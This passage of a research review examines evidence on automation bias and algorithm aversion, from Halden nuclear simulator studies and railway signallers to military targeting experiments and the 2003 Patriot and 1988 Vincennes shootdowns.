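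**The procedure system did not fail in the Halden scenarios.** To test the lumberjack effect, they argued, the system itself has to fail, for example by shutting down, recommending a wrong step or not reporting a critical fault. In the Halden scenarios, a valve broke. The procedure system could not move on because the conditions for the next step were not met, but it was otherwise working. A working aid may well help a crew manage a broken valve, and a more automated aid may help more. If so, there is no reason to expect the crew to do worse with more automation. This objection matters most for automation bias, because the operators never had to recognise and reject wrong advice.

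**The experiment did not measure routine performance.** The lumberjack effect is a trade-off in which more automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when the automation fails. Measuring only failures limits what the experiment can show about the benefits of automation. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the result for failures, because that part of the prediction can be wrong on its own.

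**The test of situation awareness was doubtful.** After each scenario, operators rated how important various readings, such as pressures and temperatures, had been, and the researchers compared their answers with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that by the end of a scenario, operators might have worked out what had been happening. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the valve had troubled the crews throughout, so the operators were not looking back on an isolated event. They also pointed out that the meta-analysis had accepted loose evidence of situation awareness, including people's errors. Their complaint about double standards is fair, but it does not make the Halden questionnaire a good measure of what operators knew when the valve stuck. The reported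 rise in awareness is probably the least secure of the main findings.

Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference in performance. Jamieson and Skraaning addressed this in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) with a larger analysis that added data from two more scenarios in the same series. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the statistical power of this analysis at 0.94, meaning it had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. A large effect therefore seems unlikely in these scenarios, though the analysis could have missed a small one.

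**The operators' ratings fitted the lumberjack effect.** Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had played down the results that least suited their argument. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that operators might simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. Both explanations are plausible. Experienced operators may sense that a system would leave them unprepared for a worse emergency than the one they have just handled, and a performance score from a manageable emergency would not reveal this. But people also complain about new software that does them no harm, so the ratings justify further tests more than they show worse performance.

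Wickens and colleagues concluded that it was still unclear whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex real work. Jamieson and Skraaning remained sceptical that it does.

### What counts as a failure

Skraaning and Jamieson returned to the first objection in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which argues that researchers define automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly. They used three aviation events to show what the narrow definition leaves out. In one, the 2009 crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 near Amsterdam, a faulty altimeter gave the automatic throttle the wrong height, and the throttle cut the engines' power as if the aircraft were landing. The throttle responded to that reading as its designers intended, but to the pilots it had obviously failed.

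They proposed three categories of failure. An elementary failure is a fault in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power. A systemic failure comes from something the automation is connected to, such as a sensor that supplies wrong data. In a breakdown of interaction, the design misleads people, for instance by hiding which mode the system is in. Under this scheme, the stuck valve at Halden would be a reasonable test, because real automation often fails when something around it breaks.

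Many military failures would be systemic in this sense. A model that correctly recognises a building in a photograph taken months ago may still recommend the wrong target if different people now use the building. The wider definition therefore makes laboratory research more relevant to war, but it does not fully answer Wickens and colleagues, because the stuck valve only stopped the procedure system from continuing, whereas the altimeter made the throttle do something wrong and an old photograph can make software give a wrong recommendation.

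Fifteen commentaries followed in the same journal. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, wanted to place failures within a larger system of several people and several machines. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offered a complementary classification. Endsley was the harshest critic, though she agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson about the stuck valve, which she considered representative of many real failures. She argued that after the first scenario, another stuck valve would hardly have surprised the crews. They also had a checklist and no competing tasks, conditions in which automation should do the least harm.

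Skraaning and Jamieson answered that crews had to handle several problems at once, and that many found the solution late or not at all, even after seeing a similar fault. If so, the crews were busy enough for their attention to lapse, which makes the absence of a performance effect harder to explain away.

Endsley also thought Skraaning and Jamieson had misunderstood the claim. She argued that the lumberjack effect makes bad outcomes more likely but not certain, so a few studies that do not find it cannot refute it. Competing tasks, training and display design all affect how likely those outcomes are. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the published model predicts harm from more automation in general, and that if harm depends on these other conditions, the model's supporters should rewrite it to include them. By this point both sides accepted that the effect of automation depends on circumstances.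 They still disagreed about whether the general rule is useful to a designer who doesn't know which circumstances matter.

As evidence from outside the laboratory, Endsley cited 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation. She judged that in 58% of them the crew had been out of the loop or had lost situation awareness. These cases are good evidence that experts can lose track of automated systems. But they include only flights on which something went wrong, so they cannot show that the problem becomes more common as automation increases.

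Skraaning and Jamieson accepted one of Endsley's criticisms of the three categories, that nobody had shown that people react differently to different kinds of failure. The Halden researchers have begun simulator studies of systemic failures to find out whether they do. The answer could greatly affect how well laboratory findings transfer. Laboratory aids usually fail at random, so participants can learn how often they fail but not when. Real systems often fail in recognisable conditions, such as fog or an unusual mode of operation, and experienced users can learn to check more carefully then. An army that replaces its software every few months would give its analysts less chance to learn these conditions.

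### Railway signallers under disruption

*Impact of Automation*, by Balfe, Sharples and Wilson, tested six expert British railway signallers with automation they already knew well. All had at least five years' experience at the same large London signal box. On a training simulator of the area they normally controlled, they worked for 30 minutes at each of three levels of automation. At the lowest level, they set the route for every train manually. At the middle level, they could fix a route that all trains would follow until they cancelled it. At the highest level, software set routes from the timetable and resolved conflicts between trains. Halfway through each session, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed.

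The simulator's score for performance against the timetable averaged 75% with manual control, 82% with fixed routes and 85% with full route-setting. The difference between the two automated conditions was not significant. Average workload on a nine-point scale fell from 5.0 to 3.8 to 2.7 across the three conditions. These results fit the lumberjack effect's prediction that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload. The improvement over manual control was large enough to be significant with only six people.

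The results also hinted at a drawback of automation. When the platform closed, workload rose most in the most automated condition, from 1.8 to 3.7, as signallers who had only been watching had to work out where trains should go. Even then, they reported less workload than in the other two conditions. We don't know whether they also made worse decisions, because the simulator gave only one performance score for the whole half-hour. Balfe and colleagues did not measure situation awareness because no validated test existed for signallers.

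The signallers' behaviour suggests that expertise can help when operators know the software's weaknesses and have a quick way to restrain it. The route-setting software was unreliable during disruption, so the signallers placed electronic reminders on parts of the track to stop it from sending trains there. They did this far more with full route-setting than in the other conditions. Earlier research had found signallers using reminders to control the software even when there was no safety problem. However, someone told the signallers exactly when the trouble began, whereas an analyst with a wrong target label gets no such warning.

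### Degree of automation and wrong advice

The nuclear dispute is about whether the effect of more automation on failures depends on the crew's expertise and the complexity of the work. If Jamieson and Skraaning are right, more automation does not make failures worse for expert crews in complex work. Those crews might still follow wrong advice, but the stuck-valve experiment did not test this because it gave them none.

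The meta-analysis is not much more informative about commission errors. Its correlation for breakdowns comes from experiments in which the automation stopped completely and people had to take over by hand. The team treated commission and omission errors only as indirect signs of poor situation awareness, and merged them with the results of questionnaires and other tests. This is a reasonable way to study who copes best when a machine stops, but a poor guide to targeting, where a crash is obvious to everyone and the greater danger is a plausible but wrong recommendation from software that seems to be working normally.

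Neither side's evidence settles whether an army's software should only label targets or also recommend weapons. The strongest figure in favour of only labelling seems to come from two experiments, and the Halden crews handled a failure about as well with more automated procedures as with manual ones. But those crews had trained for years on a plant whose physics they understood, and no enemy was trying to deceive them. An army could reasonably keep people involved in choosing weapons for legal or moral reasons, but it should not assume that human-factors research has shown this to be safer when the operators are experts.

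Process control does offer a more direct way to study commission errors. In the experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers recorded which readings people checked before accepting it. Repeating the experiment with licensed crews on a full-scope simulator would show whether expert operators follow wrong advice less often than non-experts, a question barely examined in the lumberjack dispute.

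## The case from military experiments that soldiers distrust machine advice

Several recent military experiments gave soldiers wrong advice, which the nuclear experiments never gave operators, or asked soldiers to choose between advice from a machine and advice from a person. The results have encouraged the view that soldiers discount machine advice more than they defer to it. If so, the danger is that they will reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew rejected the identification.

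### An aircraft-identification task

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They could go by the taper of the wing, the shape of the wingtip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to answer and could not see all the features clearly.

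In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The survey described each adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to avoid it, people with a little to overestimate their understanding and rely on it too much, and people with a lot to know when to check. They combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index and estimated how often people would change their answer after AI advice. The estimate was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to a peak of 25% and fell to 16% at the top.

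The curve shows how often people changed their answers, including from wrong to right, so it doesn't measure automation bias. An appendix comes closer by comparing switches to right and wrong answers among people who had done badly during practice. Among those with the least AI background, about half of the switches were to the right answer, and the share rose to nearly 70% as background increased. Knowledge of AI may therefore help people tell good advice from bad. The top of the curve is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

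Horowitz and Kahn defended using civilians by arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently. Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often.

The cadets were also much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the civilians. With only two possible answers, 52% is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to keep their first answer. The difference in reliance remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill.

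The two groups also took the survey three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this does not matter because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That argument is good for comparing the groups' skill at the task, but weaker for comparing their reliance on AI, which may have changed as people got used to AI tools. The researchers attribute some of the cadets' greater AI background to those three years.

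They suggest that military education made the cadets more discerning, but accept that they cannot prove it. The kind of person who applies to West Point might explain the result just as well. Nationality or sex might too, since the civilians came from nine countries and 43% of them were men, compared with 72% of the cadets. A new sample of American students in 2025 would have removed at least the differences in date and country.

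### What the percentages count

The published rates of 3.9% and 9.0% appear to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets each played five easier rounds, and AI gave advice in 44% of rounds overall. That implies about 519 easier rounds with advice, close to the paper's total of 516. The advice was wrong about half the time, so the rates for wrong advice alone should be about twice as high, at 8% and 18%. The researchers' statistical model gave similar rates.

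Even these figures include rounds in which the AI could not have misled the participant, because the participant's first answer was already wrong and the wrong advice agreed with it. A more useful measure is how often people gave up a right answer. If participants were as accurate in the easier rounds as during practice, the cadets gave up about 10% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the civilians about 35%.

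The figures for algorithm aversion, 44.4% and 45.1%, have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues counted a round as aversion when the AI gave correct advice and the participant did not switch to it, but a participant whose first answer was right had nothing to switch to. The paper describes limiting the analysis to advice that contradicted the first answer, yet its totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. An example screen also shows an adviser agreeing with the participant's earlier answer, so such rounds did occur.

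The cadets' 229 cases of "aversion" would make up about 89% of the rounds in which they received correct advice. Cadets who scored 77% in practice are unlikely to have been wrong at first, and then rejected the correct advice, in nine out of ten such rounds, so in most of these cases the cadet probably agreed with the AI. The table shows how much the rates depend on the denominator. The rows marked as estimates assume that half the advice was correct, and those that mention a first answer also assume that participants were as accurate as in practice.

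| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| – as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| – as a share of rounds with wrong advice (estimate) | 8% | 18% |
| – as a share of rounds with wrong advice and a right first answer (estimate) | 10% | 35% |
| Did not switch to correct advice | 229 | 718 |
| – as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
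| – as a share of rounds with correct advice (estimate) | 89% | 90% |
| Rejected correct advice after a wrong first answer (estimate) | 51% | 80% |

The last row is sensitive to the assumed number of rounds with correct advice. If the cadets had received correct advice in 12 more rounds than assumed, their figure would fall to about a third, and with 12 fewer it would rise to about 70%. The published counts are therefore not enough to establish how often cadets rejected good advice that they disagreed with, or whether they did so as often as civilians. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

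Participants also had to examine the aircraft and commit to an answer before they saw any advice. The experiment therefore mainly measures whether advice changes a judgement people have already made, rather than whether it replaces their own search for evidence. In Skitka's flight task, by contrast, the monitor alerted students to events while they were busy with other things. An analyst using Maven may also see the yellow box before forming an opinion about what is inside it. So some of the difference between the cadets' 8% and the 65% in Skitka's study may come from the procedure rather than from anything about soldiers.

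### Machines compared with human advisers

To show that soldiers distrust machines in particular, researchers have to compare responses to the same advice from an AI and from a human, because soldiers might ignore both equally often. At West Point, cadets changed their answer in 6.5% of rounds after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice, not a significant difference. Testing mattered more than whether the adviser was human. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. The paper's summary tables give a higher overall rate, 14%, so these figures are more useful for comparing conditions than as absolute rates. The cadets' responses look more like sensible caution about untested advice than distrust of machines.

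In the nine-country survey, people switched their answers most often when advised by a well-tested human analyst. But when testing was incomplete, they followed the AI more often than the human.

French military pilots showed a clearer preference for people. In *Confiance et biais d'automatisation*, Marchand, Maille and colleagues (2024) studied 37 student pilots and 37 operational pilots and navigators with real experience of close air support, which means attacking ground targets near friendly troops. In each of 64 rounds, participants saw two satellite images of possible targets, one from a soldier on the ground who guides aircraft to targets and the other from an autonomous drone with AI. A label gave each source's reliability as 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%. Participants had five seconds to choose an image.

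When both sources were equally reliable, the older, more experienced pilots chose the soldier's image 71% of the time, although the researchers had expected them to favour the AI. The students also preferred the soldier, but less strongly.

The results for unequal sources better show how this preference affected decisions. When the soldier was more reliable, the operational pilots followed him in 89% of rounds. When the AI was more reliable, they followed it in 72%. The students followed the more reliable source less often, in 76% and 63% of rounds respectively. Experience was therefore associated with both more attention to reliability and a preference for the human source. The operational pilots still followed the soldier in 28% of the rounds in which the AI was more reliable, which is perhaps the best evidence of algorithm aversion in any of these military experiments.

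The evidence is still limited. The researchers balanced the images so that neither was more likely to be chosen on its own merits, and there was no correct target to find. The experiment therefore shows which source pilots preferred, but not whether they would notice that a source was wrong. Every operational pilot was also older than every student, so the effects of age and experience cannot be separated. Pilots may also value a soldier on the ground for reasons that a reliability label does not remove, such as having worked with such soldiers before.

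The largest study of this kind, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), examined a targeting decision in two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a detailed replica of an AI system that a military uses for targeting for the experiments. The same researchers had treated it as an open question, in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, whether soldiers would defer to AI because it seemed objective or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and doubts about who would be accountable.

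Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from software. The gap was largest when the strike would cause a lot of harm to civilians and their property. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky adds that this is a single study with clear limitations.

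The finding is about which source soldiers favour, and soldiers who prefer human intelligence can still make many commission errors with an AI. Suppose that human analysts and an AI each recommend 20 mistaken strikes, and officers approve 15 of the analysts' and 12 of the AI's. The officers are warier of the AI, but they have still approved 60% of its mistakes. Neither the paper's abstract nor Shereshevsky's essay mentions any recommendation that the researchers knew to be wrong, and without wrong recommendations nobody can count commission errors.

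A lower approval rate for AI isn't necessarily a mistake, either. An officer with good reason to think the software is less reliable than an experienced analyst should approve fewer of its targets. To call the lower rate aversion, researchers would need to know how accurate each source was, or at least tell participants that the two were equally accurate, as the French team did.

### What explanations change

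In the second Israeli experiment, participants saw more of the information behind each recommendation. Schneier (2026) reproduces the paper's abstract in *AI for Military Support*, where a commenter who had looked at the paper wrote that these scenarios included three pieces of source data. Shereshevsky reports that the gap between intelligence from humans and intelligence from AI disappeared with the extra detail. According to the abstract, participants also evaluated the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully.

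This suggests that part of the distrust came from not knowing what the software had based its recommendation on. An analyst can normally question a colleague about a source, so a machine's recommendation may seem to offer less if it comes without its basis. If this held up, it would be useful, because an army can change what an interface displays more easily than it can change soldiers' attitudes to technology.

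But the gap could have closed because officers approved more of the strikes the AI recommended, or because the extra detail revealed weaknesses in the intelligence and they approved fewer of the strikes human analysts recommended. The gap's disappearance does not show which happened, and people living near the targets would face more strikes in the first case and fewer in the second.

If officers did approve more AI-recommended strikes, it matters which strikes they approved. A good explanation might lead an officer to reject a bad target by showing that a phone intercept was six months old, while a poor one might make a weak recommendation look well researched. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review, which found that explanations that are too simple or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little AI background.

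To test whether explanations help officers judge the AI better or only make them trust it more, researchers would have to attach explanations to recommendations known to be right or wrong. If explanations raised approval of right recommendations from 60% to 80% and of wrong ones from 30% to 50%, officers would trust the AI more but judge it no better. If approval of right recommendations rose while approval of wrong ones fell, the explanations would be working as their designers hope. An experiment that measures only the gap between two sources could report the same success in both cases.

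### Advice that is right half the time

Australian researchers did use advice that they knew to be wrong. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes experiments in which 81 trainee officers played a gunner protecting soldiers on a reconnaissance mission. Each watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds in which a person appeared near the soldiers. The person carried a rifle or a camera in one set of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. Participants could fire by clicking a mouse, but only after positively identifying hostile intent.

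Some clips had boxes and labels like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that identifies objects in video. The labels were correct in a third of the clips, wrong in a third and missing in the rest. The labels did not significantly affect participants' decisions. Among the first 54 participants, 78.6% of decisions were right with correct labels, 78.2% with none and 75.9% with wrong ones.

The researchers suspected that the footage had been too clear for the labels to matter, so they darkened and blurred it for the other 27 participants. This time participants made the right decision 72.2% of the time with wrong labels, 69.4% with correct labels and 66.7% with no labels. (The paper assigns these percentages to one set of clips, but they match its averages for both sets together.) Wrong labels are unlikely to have helped, so this order is probably due to chance. With only about 108 decisions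 for each kind of label, the second round could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points. But an effect as large as the one in Skitka's flight task seems unlikely.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report that participants were more accurate when they should have held their fire than when they should have shot, and interpret this as hesitation to pull the trigger. Their statistical model suggests the opposite. In the clear footage, it estimates a 94% chance of the right decision when a person in military clothing carries a rifle, but only 32% when he carries a camera. This means participants usually shot the man carrying the camera, which had an unusual shape.

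The researchers cite rates of 96.1% for holding fire and 68.9% for shooting as evidence of hesitation. These figures make more sense as the share of each kind of decision that was right than as accuracy rates for unarmed and armed people. Unarmed and armed people appeared equally often, so those accuracy rates would average 82.5%, but the paper reports an overall accuracy of 77.6%. If so, participants were nearly always right when they held their fire, but almost a third of their shots hit someone with a camera or a phone.

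Someone who believed a correct label might have spared an unarmed man, but correct labels did not significantly reduce mistakes. This supports the view that soldiers can give too little attention to a machine, and it shows that civilians may be harmed as a result.

The participants nevertheless had good reasons to ignore the labels. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues explain in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the researchers had told participants in advance that the labels could be wrong. Many participants said they stopped trusting the AI after the first mistake they noticed. This was reasonable because half of the labels were wrong, so they gave almost no information about whether a person was armed.

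The aircraft task has the same problem. The AI's advice was right about half the time, so a cadet who always followed it would have scored about 50%. Cadets scored 77% when practising without it. Ignoring the AI was therefore a better strategy than always following it, but the researchers would have recorded this as algorithm aversion whenever the advice was right. The cadets did not know how often the advice was wrong, but in the easier rounds they could check it against the picture.

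Experimenters need mistakes they can count, but an experiment with very unreliable advice cannot show that soldiers would reject good advice. The Australian team suggests that future experiments use labels that are right 80% of the time. That would still be well below the rate for Skitka's monitor, which announced 94% of events.

### Stated trust and actual choices

Surveys of senior officers also seem to contradict the idea that soldiers defer blindly to machines. Lushenko's *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) reports a survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge imaginary systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects their trust. According to his Brookings article *Trust but verify*, he varied nine attributes of military AI.

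Officers trusted AI more when it was precise, served a non-lethal purpose, and was subject to some human control and international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko argues that this contradicts earlier claims that military personnel uncritically leave decisions to machines. The survey shows that these officers have standards for when to trust AI, but because it asked about imaginary systems, it cannot show whether they would apply those standards to a particular recommendation during an operation.

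Other experiments cast doubt on whether attitudes closely predict behaviour. More cadets at West Point disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians leaned the other way. Yet the cadets followed AI advice about as often as human advice. In Australia, participants who watched the blurred clips said wrong labels had harmed their decisions in 45% of cases, but their decisions were no worse with wrong labels. The mismatch was more dangerous in Mosier's engine-fire study, where airline pilots broke their own rule about warning messages.

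### Whether high stakes make people cautious

Shereshevsky cites research in which people become reluctant to rely on machines when the risks are high. This is a reason to expect distrust in war, where a strike may kill civilians. The Israeli results fit his argument, since the preference for human intelligence was strongest when collateral damage would be high. If he is right, students in a flight simulation are a poor guide to how soldiers will behave, because the students had little to lose.

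Studies disagree about whether people rely less on automation when risk is high. Marchand and colleagues cite several studies in which they did. But they also cite a 2012 experiment by Lyons and Stokes with 40 people from an air base, who chose an automated aid over a human one more often as the risk increased. In a similar experiment with 126 students, Pearson and colleagues found no significant difference between the two aids. Marchand and colleagues suggest that age and work experience might explain the disagreement, yet the experienced pilots in their own study preferred the human.

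Caution can also lead people to accept a machine's advice. Approving a strike may seem the more frightening choice when civilians are near the target, but an air-defence crew may be more afraid to ignore a warning of an incoming missile. Skitka's written scenarios suggested that people avoid whichever danger is most vivid to them, so the same officer might doubt an AI's target but believe its missile warning. Participants shown the Australian clips were closer to the missile crew's position, because their job was to protect soldiers on the ground, and most of their errors were shooting unarmed people. None of these experiments tested whether such a threat makes people more willing to believe a machine's alarm.

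The stakes were also imaginary. The cadets at West Point took a survey with a median length of 12 minutes for bonus points worth 0.1% of their course grade. Kahn and colleagues gave the pace of war as one reason to expect automation bias, but their experiment compared two groups of people and recreated none of the pressure of battle except a time limit. Defense One (2026) nevertheless reported that the researchers wanted to test whether such pressure would make soldiers more inclined to trust faulty advice. Real danger might make soldiers more careful, or too frightened or hurried to check the advice. A reader of Schneier's blog wondered whether the Israeli participants behaved better than usual because researchers were watching, given press reports that operators in Gaza approved targets in as little as 20 seconds.

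The experiments may also have been too short to produce complacency. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, complacency took about 20 minutes to appear, and only in people with other tasks to do. The Australian session lasted about 20 minutes including a questionnaire, and the aircraft survey was shorter. Neither gave participants a second task. Participants were not tired, and none had received months of correct recommendations from the machine. The experiments therefore measured how soldiers react to an unfamiliar machine, whereas the attentional model predicts that people check a reliable machine less as they gain experience with it.

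These experiments also leave out most omission errors. Kahn and colleagues say they could not measure them, because participants who received no advice had no second chance to answer. The French pilots always had two images to choose from, and the Israeli participants always had a proposed strike to consider. The Australian researchers removed all the labels from some clips. This provides a baseline, but detection software does not usually fail that way. A proper test would label the vehicles, the buildings and the friendly soldiers and leave an armed man unmarked. A gunner who has learned to reject wrong labels might still miss him, because there would be no wrong label to notice.

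## The case from military operations that combat makes over-reliance worse

Many lawyers and human-factors specialists expect danger, fatigue and orders from above to make people rely on machines more. The experiments with soldiers left out these conditions. The evidence for this view comes mainly from operations that went wrong. Its proponents often cite the Patriot missile system, with which the US Army shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

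### Why war might make the bias worse

The most obvious reason is time pressure, since someone with a minute to decide can check less than someone with an hour. Software can also nominate targets faster than a staff can examine them. Military hierarchy may add to the problem, because a junior analyst who rejects a target is questioning a system that senior officers have approved. If those officers want more targets, a rejection can also look like poor performance.

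Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, apply this kind of argument to Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza. They think targeting software may restrict or even exclude human involvement in legally important decisions, and that speed, cognitive bias and system errors can distort oversight. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn that people may not think critically enough about what the software recommends, but accept that the software could also have humanitarian benefits. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making* for the International Committee of the Red Cross, similarly argue that AI should support human decision-makers, not replace them.

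Long quiet periods may do as much harm as sudden pressure. After the Patriot shootdowns, the general in charge of Army air defence asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic" (quoted in Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the study that followed, considers it unrealistic to expect such vigilance from crews.

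### Two friendly aircraft

On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi missiles when its display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The system sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

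The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists many contributing causes:

- The software's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, and the airmen did not know.
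- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal, which all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic.
- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had followed the rules for self-defence. American investigators agreed and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

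Jovchevski and colleagues cite the 2003 shootdowns as examples of automation bias, but the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little evidence that the machine was wrong. Their one check, the electronic query, supported the machine's classification. They could have waited for more evidence, but waiting might have killed them if the classification had been right.

In the second shootdown, on 2 April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala. According to the US Central Command summary described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and alerted the command centre, which made the same mistake. A second battery then also reported a missile. Each report made the others seem more convincing, and the command centre ordered the launch.

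Hawley gives a different account. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired, so units put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference created a false missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but he didn't know, or had forgotten, that a ready launcher would fire by itself. The missile flew towards the false track, and its seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

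Neither shootdown is a clear example of a commission error. If Central Command's account is right, people may have trusted one another as much as they trusted the machine. If Hawley's account is right, the weapon fired automatically and nobody accepted a recommendation, so the case falls outside decision support. In that account, the fatal mistake was a misunderstanding about which mode the system was in.

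The standby order is also evidence against the idea that war only makes people rely more on automation. Within days of one visible failure, units in combat were trying to rely less on the software, although the method they found for restraining it was a bad one.

### How an army teaches trust

Hawley blames the Army more than the crews. In the 1991 Gulf War, units had used the Patriot's automatic mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and the Army concluded that it worked. Over the next decade, the Army cut training and put less experienced soldiers in the crews. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that operational tests had shown the software misclassifying tracks, but training and procedures did not reflect this. Crews practised routines until they could perform them without thinking. Hawley calls the result automation bias but insists that the operators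 did what the Army had trained them to do.

The Patriot was also set up for a different kind of war. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that its largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack. But crews in Iraq faced nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. The electronic identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. A 2003 Army briefing had already recommended operating the Patriot manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

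A comparison with the US Navy supports Hawley's emphasis on the organisation. In their 2024 brief, Kahn and colleagues point out that the Navy's Aegis system has much the same automatic functions as the Patriot. The two services nevertheless gave their crews very different instructions about how far to trust the systems. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, whereas the Navy assigned several sailors to identify each radar track, even when the software could do it, and warned them in a 1991 training manual that the identification equipment might be faulty. The comparison is only suggestive, because it covers just two services, whose crews work in different surroundings and face different threats.

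Telling people to trust a machine can be the right policy. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of F/A-18 carrier pilots. The Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches because the computer sets the angle better than they can and manual corrections make crashes more likely. The Army's mistake was to demand the same kind of trust in software that could not reliably distinguish aircraft from missiles.

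After 2003, the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, and instructors began teaching crews how to question the system's classifications. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new control, Weapon Safe, which stops the Patriot from firing until an operator explicitly agrees. The Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and in 2017 it still had to authorise every shot. Britain decided to check each aircraft's transponder after take-off and to make sure a cockpit warning appeared whenever the transponder failed.

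Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had not made training substantially longer and still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military aircraft also used. The ship shot the airliner down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people on board.

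Kahn and colleagues present the downing of Iran Air Flight 655 as the opposite of the Patriot cases, with a crew rejecting a correct identification. But in a review attached to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the system had collected accurate data but could not identify types of aircraft, so people had to do that. The crew therefore had no correct identification to reject. They misread correct data, so the case is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than it first appears.

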